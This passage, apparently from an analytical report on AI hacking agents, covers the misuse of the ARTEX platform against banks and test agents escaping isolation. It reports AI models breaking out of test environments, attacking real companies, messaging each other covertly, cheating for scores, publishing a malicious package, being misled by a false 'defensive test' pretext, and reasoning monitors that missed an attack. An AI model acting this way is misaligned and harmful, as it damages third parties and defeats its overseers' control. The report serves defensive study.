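A test may be useful even if it doesn't predict real breaches. Balassone and colleagues found that changing the preset passwords on the security tools before the attack was the most effective defence in their runs. The defending agents chose whether to do this, so it wasn't a controlled comparison. But a firm that finds such a password on its own network should change it, even if the test attacker behaved little like Lazarus Group.

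Testing known techniques is also a good way to find missing alarms. If an emulated intruder copies the payroll data and no alarm goes off, the firm has found a specific gap to investigate. It can repeat the test after every software update to check that the alarms still work. Repeating a test needs less fidelity than predicting a breach, because the firm compares each result with its own earlier ones.

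A successful test is harder to interpret. A firm that detects 90 of 100 emulated techniques won't necessarily catch 90 per cent of intruders. Real intruders don't pick techniques at random, and one who knows which techniques usually set off alarms can choose from the ten the firm missed.

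## Dual use and accidental harm

An agent that can reach an office's payroll can do harm in two ways. Someone might use it to attack a firm that never agreed to a test, or a tester acting in good faith might fail to keep it inside the test network. Each risk needs its own precaution. Withholding the agent from criminals reduces the first risk, but researchers also need a well-sealed test network to stop their own copy from reaching a real company.

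Most security tools are dual use, meaning that they serve both defenders and attackers. The case against attacking agents in particular rests on four claims:

1. An agent's skills are the same whoever runs it.
2. Attackers can obtain the agent.
3. It gives them something they lacked.
4. The benefit to defenders doesn't make up for this.

The argument depends on all four, so it may be sound for some agents, but it fails for any that criminals can't get or that add nothing to what they already have.

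### ARTEX

The best-documented case of misuse involves ARTEX, a penetration-testing platform that a developer called Autumn-27 published in July 2026. According to Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026), the user supplies a target and an objective, a planning agent divides the objective into tasks, and other agents carry out the tasks with ordinary security tools and record what they find. ARTEX has no language model of its own, but once the user connects one, it needs little attention.

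Autumn-27 said the aim was to help organisations test their own security, but attackers were using the platform within weeks. At least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks since late September or been named as targets in local news reports, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026). The US security company CrowdStrike thought the attacker was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Lee's *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Shinhan Bank said about 25,000 customers were affected, and two other banks reported 119 and 89. The Shinhan data included names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits.

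On 8 October, Autumn-27 closed the source code, ended support and disclaimed responsibility for illegal use. This did little to stop the attacks, because other people had copies and kept maintaining them. Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, reports that the security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that hosted ARTEX or had done so, of which 1,608 were live and open to the internet. The count is good evidence that a developer can't take back an agent after publishing it, but it is a poor estimate of how many criminals use ARTEX, because some of the systems probably belong to legitimate testers and the count will miss those that criminals hide behind firewalls.

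Ten of the systems had exposed their entire databases by mistake, which let Check Point see what the operators had asked for and what the agents did. In a campaign against cryptocurrency services, the operator set 292 objectives and gave no further instructions. The agents produced 400,791 messages, or nearly 1,400 per objective, and 230 findings. The agents in the ten systems found and exploited some serious flaws, but the cryptocurrency campaign earned the attacker nothing, and the agents sometimes mistook a server's routine reply for a successful theft.

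Operators who leave their own databases open are probably more careless than most, so a skilled criminal might have done better with the same software.

ARTEX is one of several such tools. Check Point had earlier warned that attackers were abusing Hexstrike-AI, a red-team agent that could run more than 150 security tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation*. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, reported in November 2026 that attackers had used another open-source agent, Cairn, to breach semiconductor, defence and civil society targets. Attackers can clearly obtain any agent that its developer publishes, but this does not hold for agents that developers keep private. Unit 42 also built its own agent, Zealot, which attacks cloud systems, and presented the research as a warning to defenders, not as a release,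 according to spbavarva's *Unit 42 Zealot PoC Demonstrates AI Agents Autonomously Attacking Cloud Environments*.

### Are the skills the same whoever runs the agent?

ARTEX does the same work for a penetration tester as for a thief, because both start with a target they don't know and want a way in. Nobody can tell from the agent's behaviour whether the target's owner has given permission.

Emulation systems such as Aurora are less useful to criminals. They combine techniques that are already public and are designed for targets that their users already know. A criminal who ran one of Aurora's published attack chains against an unfamiliar network would probably get stuck at the first step whose preconditions the network didn't meet.

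This reply works well for playbooks and for planners that need a full description of the target. But an intruder who had already explored the office could supply that description, and the planner would then be as useful to the intruder as to a researcher. The reply is weak for newer systems such as CheckMate, which combine planners with language models that can discover the missing facts for themselves.

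### What attackers gain

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, agents did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work and got into several targets. The attackers had told Claude that they worked for a security firm and were running a defensive test.

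The percentage measures the amount of work, and the humans kept some of the most important parts, including choosing the targets. Anthropic also reported that Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work or secrets that were already public. The ARTEX agents made a similar mistake a year later when they reported thefts that hadn't happened.

Later cases vary in how much the agents achieved on their own. In July 2026, Unit 42 described a Chinese-speaking attacker whose agent found targets, obtained tools and started attacks without human help, but the confirmed damage came from attacks the attacker carried out by hand. In September, *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) described an attacker whose agents breached a company's network within hours. CraftedSignal's *Autonomous Agentic AI-Driven Enterprise Intrusion* (2026) puts the time at under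 ten hours, compared with about two weeks for a human red team.

| Case | What the agents did | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, reported in 2025 | 80 to 90% of the tactical work | Chose the targets and made the main decisions | Intrusions at several of about 30 targets |
| Chinese-speaking attacker, July 2026 | Found targets and started attacks | Attacked by hand as well | Confirmed damage from the manual attacks |
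| Company network, September 2026 | Acted, checked the results and planned again | Directed the operation | Breach in under ten hours |
| ARTEX cryptocurrency campaign, autumn 2026 | Everything after the objectives | Set 292 objectives | 230 findings and no income |

The comparison with a red team is an estimate, because no human team attacked the same network. If two weeks means 80 working hours, the agents were at least eight times as fast. A red team also spends time on work a criminal can skip, such as staying within the agreed limits and writing a report.

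On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were pairing automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not novel, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all of those it had seen.

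Agents can make familiar attacks more harmful by letting criminals attack many more targets, even if each attack is less likely to succeed. Suppose a criminal attacks ten offices a month by hand and gets into one. With an agent, the same criminal might attack 1,000 offices a month and get into only one in a hundred, which is ten offices. This matters most in campaigns where the criminals don't care whom they rob, and Check Point found that the ARTEX campaigns were mostly of this kind.

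It is less clear whether agents also replace skill. Lotem Finkelstein of Check Point says in Help Net Security's *AI used to help plan the break-in, now it’s doing the break-in* (2026) that the "expertise barrier" between capable attackers and the rest is disappearing. The ten exposed ARTEX systems partly support this, because their agents broke into other people's databases even though the operators couldn't or didn't secure their own. But the cryptocurrency campaign failed when the attacker had to turn access into money. The agents seem to have supplied much of the skill needed to break in, but less of what was needed to profit from it.

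The known cases may not be typical. Defense One (2026) reports Check Point's finding that the AI's role usually came to light through the attacker's own mistakes or monitoring by the company that supplied the model, and rarely through the victim's defences. Those defences may well have detected the attacks without identifying the intruder as an agent. An attacker who made no revealing mistakes and ran a downloaded model on private equipment would be much less likely to appear among the known cases.

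All of these companies sell protection against the attacks they describe, so they have a reason to emphasise the danger, but they also have the best access to evidence. The UK centre, which has no product to sell, takes a more moderate view that is consistent with the companies' main findings.

### What defenders gain

If good practice stops nearly all of these attacks, defenders who follow it lose little when criminals get agents. In August 2026, however, Unit 42 warned that AI had shifted the balance of power from defenders to attackers and that organisations were unprepared for what was coming (Kapko, 2026, *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*). The two views are compatible, because Unit 42 was describing the current state of organisations rather than what good practice could prevent, which was the UK centre's subject.

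If an office with one part-time security employee runs an agent overnight and it finds forty flaws, the office is no safer until somebody fixes them, which might take weeks. A criminal who runs the same agent against the office needs only one of the forty and can use it at once. A bank with a large security team could fix the worst flaws the next day. Publishing the agent could therefore make the bank safer and leave the office worse off.

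Cisco Talos warns that the new tools can work too fast for people to notice an attack, assess it and react in time. It recommends preparing a response in advance and using AI for defence. The experiments with defending agents suggest that AI defence can work, at least against older models.

Defenders also need recordings of attacks by agents, and this need has grown in the past year. *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) describes campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools but left distinct traces of how they operated. A detector trained on those traces might catch agents that older detectors miss. The recordings of Claude Opus 4.6 imitating five government groups could be useful training data for a firm that expects attacks by agents, even though they are a poor substitute for recordings of the real groups.

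Amazon executives say that attackers with AI hacking tools can move quickly and blend in even when the tools leave recognisable traces (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Artex and other AI hacking tools are giving government defenders less time*).

The misuse argument is strong for a complete agent that anyone can download and use against an unfamiliar network, but weak for recordings and for playbooks that depend on a particular target. Even for ARTEX, it is hard to tell how much harm publication caused, because the suspect in the Korean attacks also used an ordinary coding agent and other free attacking agents existed. Some of the attacks would probably have happened anyway, perhaps more slowly.

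### What researchers could release

Researchers who build an attacking agent can publish some of their work without releasing the agent itself. The table gives rough judgements of how much each option helps defenders and attackers, since neither has been measured.

| Release | Example | Help to defenders | Help to attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled recordings | *LMDG*, *CAM-LDS*, ADS-24/Crate | High: they can test and train detectors | Low: mainly hints about which steps go unnoticed |
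| Playbooks and a matching test network | *CAM-LDS* | High: they can repeat the attack and record whatever a new detector reads | Low to moderate: useful where a victim has the same weaknesses |
| A platform with a library of steps | Caldera | High: they can build their own tests | Moderate: the attacker still has to know what to do with it |
| A complete agent | ARTEX | High for testing unfamiliar networks, lower for making test data | High: the attacker only has to name a target and an objective |

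Recordings help defenders the most relative to how much they help attackers. Making them public also improves them, because other researchers can look for mistakes, as Galal did with Edge-IIoTset. Recordings can still do some harm, since the results for *CAM-LDS* show which attack steps two common detectors missed, and an attacker could favor those steps. But both detectors are free, so an attacker could find this out without the data.

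Publishing playbooks adds more risk than publishing recordings alone, but the added risk is modest if the playbooks use flaws that software makers have already fixed. Playbooks also help defenders a great deal. Choi and colleagues could test Aurora's attack chains only because its developers had published them, and a recording alone would not have been enough.

For someone who only wants test data, an agent's attacks are more useful than the agent. The developer can publish the attacks as playbooks, with the recordings and the code that builds the test network. This gives defenders varied, repeatable attacks without giving criminals software that can choose a new route through a stranger's network. However, outsiders can't check how the agent behaves when something unexpected happens, or test it against a new defender. The developer could partly address this by running the agent for other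 researchers on request, on the developer's own test network.

Withholding an agent achieves less when criminals can already download one that is just as good, so the developer should consider how much the new agent would add to what is freely available. Now that ARTEX is available, another platform of similar ability would help attackers little, but an agent that could get through a hardened network on a cheap model would help them a lot. Publication is hard to reverse, so if the developer is unsure, it makes sense to publish the recordings first and decide about the agent later.

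### Access to the models

ARTEX and similar platforms get their ability from a language model, so the companies that supply models can also limit misuse. Anthropic's generally available models come with classifiers, programs that read requests and answers and block prohibited work such as writing malware. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), evaluators and some early partners get versions with these safeguards reduced so that they can measure what a model can do or use it for defence. Claude Mythos 5 runs without the cyber safeguards and is available only to selected partners.

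The 2025 espionage campaign shows why a user's stated purpose is a weak basis for such access. Anyone can claim to be a penetration tester, and an attacker's requests look the same as a real tester's. Checking the user's identity and which networks they have permission to attack takes longer, but both are harder to fake than a stated purpose.

Safeguards also push some attackers to other models. In the ten exposed ARTEX systems, only the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 intervened, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. Most of the ten were already using Chinese models, especially from DeepSeek. In July, by contrast, Check Point had told Defense One that criminals still preferred the major commercial providers. Ten systems are too few to show that this preference has changed, particularly as they all ran one Chinese developer's platform.

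Losing access to the best model still sets an attacker back, because the models that anyone can download have tended to do worse in the test networks. The safeguards therefore give defenders time, probably months, until those models catch up.

Model safeguards also hinder defenders. The programmer and writer Willison argues that unequal access to models is hurting people's ability to secure their software. A security employee at a small firm is less likely than a large company to qualify for special access, yet has the most to gain from an expert assistant. If safeguards block that employee's legitimate requests while a criminal gets similar help from a permissive model, they give the criminal an advantage. Safeguards work best when they block attacks on strangers' systems but let everyone do ordinary defensive work, such as reading logs and fixing flaws.

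### Test agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, OpenAI was running models on a difficult set of hacking exercises when the models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the answers to the exercises. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* recounts that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, shut the models out within days and reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing where it came from. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own test was responsible.

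The disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions. A wider search of about 481 million records confirmed a fourth incident and found no others of similar severity.

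Other developers had the same problem. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies. Meta and Google confirmed the incidents. The UK AI Security Institute disclosed in August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet in one of the institute's tests.

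#### What failed in the isolation

| Tester | Intended isolation | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No internet access, and separate runs unable to communicate | The models exploited flaws in an internal service that supplied software to the test machines and could itself reach the internet |
| Anthropic, with its partner Irregular | No internet access | A misconfiguration left the internet open, and the instructions set no limits on where to look |
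| UK AI Security Institute | None: the model had internet access on purpose | The model went beyond what the testers had authorised |

OpenAI's isolation was the strongest of the three, but its failure was the most alarming. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents that were supposed to work alone used the internal service to leave messages for one another, shared their findings and divided up the work. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a resulting outage in July didn't understand its significance. They rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and the agents found new ways out.

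Impossible tasks made matters worse, because an agent that can't solve a task by the permitted route has more reason to look for another. The 198 exercises that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22 per cent of the 898 exercises, but 93 per cent of those that the agents discussed in their messages during the incident. Most of the agents already had the correct answer but carried on attacking because they wrongly believed that the scoring system required more.

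All four incidents in Anthropic's tests occurred during exercises in which Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from an invented organisation. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but it did, so it did not have to break out of the test environment. In one exercise, the invented company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four separate runs. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

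#### What the developers concluded

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, since Claude had apparently believed that everything it met was part of the exercise. Anthropic revised this view in September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and to recklessness, a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

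The evidence for the change came mostly from replaying parts of the runs with altered information. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence one piece at a time and without the history of the attack, were much more likely to recognise a real system. This is fairly strong evidence that the misleading instructions did not fully explain the model's behaviour.

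Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often in replays that contained clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped on its own after realising that its target was real. Anthropic first took this as an encouraging sign, but the model continued the attack in most replays.

In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly in this case, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30 per cent is hard to interpret. Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that Claude had hidden its actions or pursued a goal beyond the exercise. Anthropic was assessing its own product, but it has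 given METR, an independent evaluation organisation, wide access to investigate.

OpenAI also blamed both its security and its models, which it said had cheated to get a better score, persisted with apparently impossible tasks, communicated without authorisation and adopted one another's goals. It called the incident a "warning shot" and promised stricter isolation and closer monitoring of the models' written reasoning. According to OpenAI's technical report, the safeguards on its public products would have detected the activity as unsafe, but the test ran with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

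McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, called the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story". That is fair as far as prevention goes, and Anthropic believes its own incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed as intended. But the models' behaviour determines how much harm follows when containment fails, and some failures will occur over many thousands of test runs.

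#### Precautions for test networks

In August 2026, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a common set of practices:

- Seal the environment from the internet by default, and check this before every evaluation.
- Let the model try to escape under close supervision before the real tests begin.
- Confirm that each exercise has a solution.
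- State which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if the isolation fails, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as the test runs, and stop any run that goes outside its limits.

Written limits matter more as test networks become more realistic. A convincing copy of an office network is good for measuring what an agent can do, but it is also harder for the agent to tell apart from a real one it has reached by mistake, so the agent can't be expected to work out the boundary from how things look.

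The risk also depends on how the agent chooses its steps. A playbook attacks only the addresses in its file, so it can reach an outside network through a typing error but doesn't search for new targets. A planner can choose its own steps, within the limits of its action library and target list. A language model can come up with a new route, including one out of the test network. Researchers who only need recordings of attacks can therefore reduce the risk by replaying saved playbooks instead of running the agent again.

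Some tests, like the UK institute's, need the internet, so isolation can't protect people outside the test. Anthropic's practices allow such tests of its unreleased models only if the testers can reliably detect and stop a run that leaves its permitted scope. Its own trials suggest that this is possible but depends on the type of monitor. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents. Other monitors, which read the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 attack because the reasoning led them to classify the victims as simulated.
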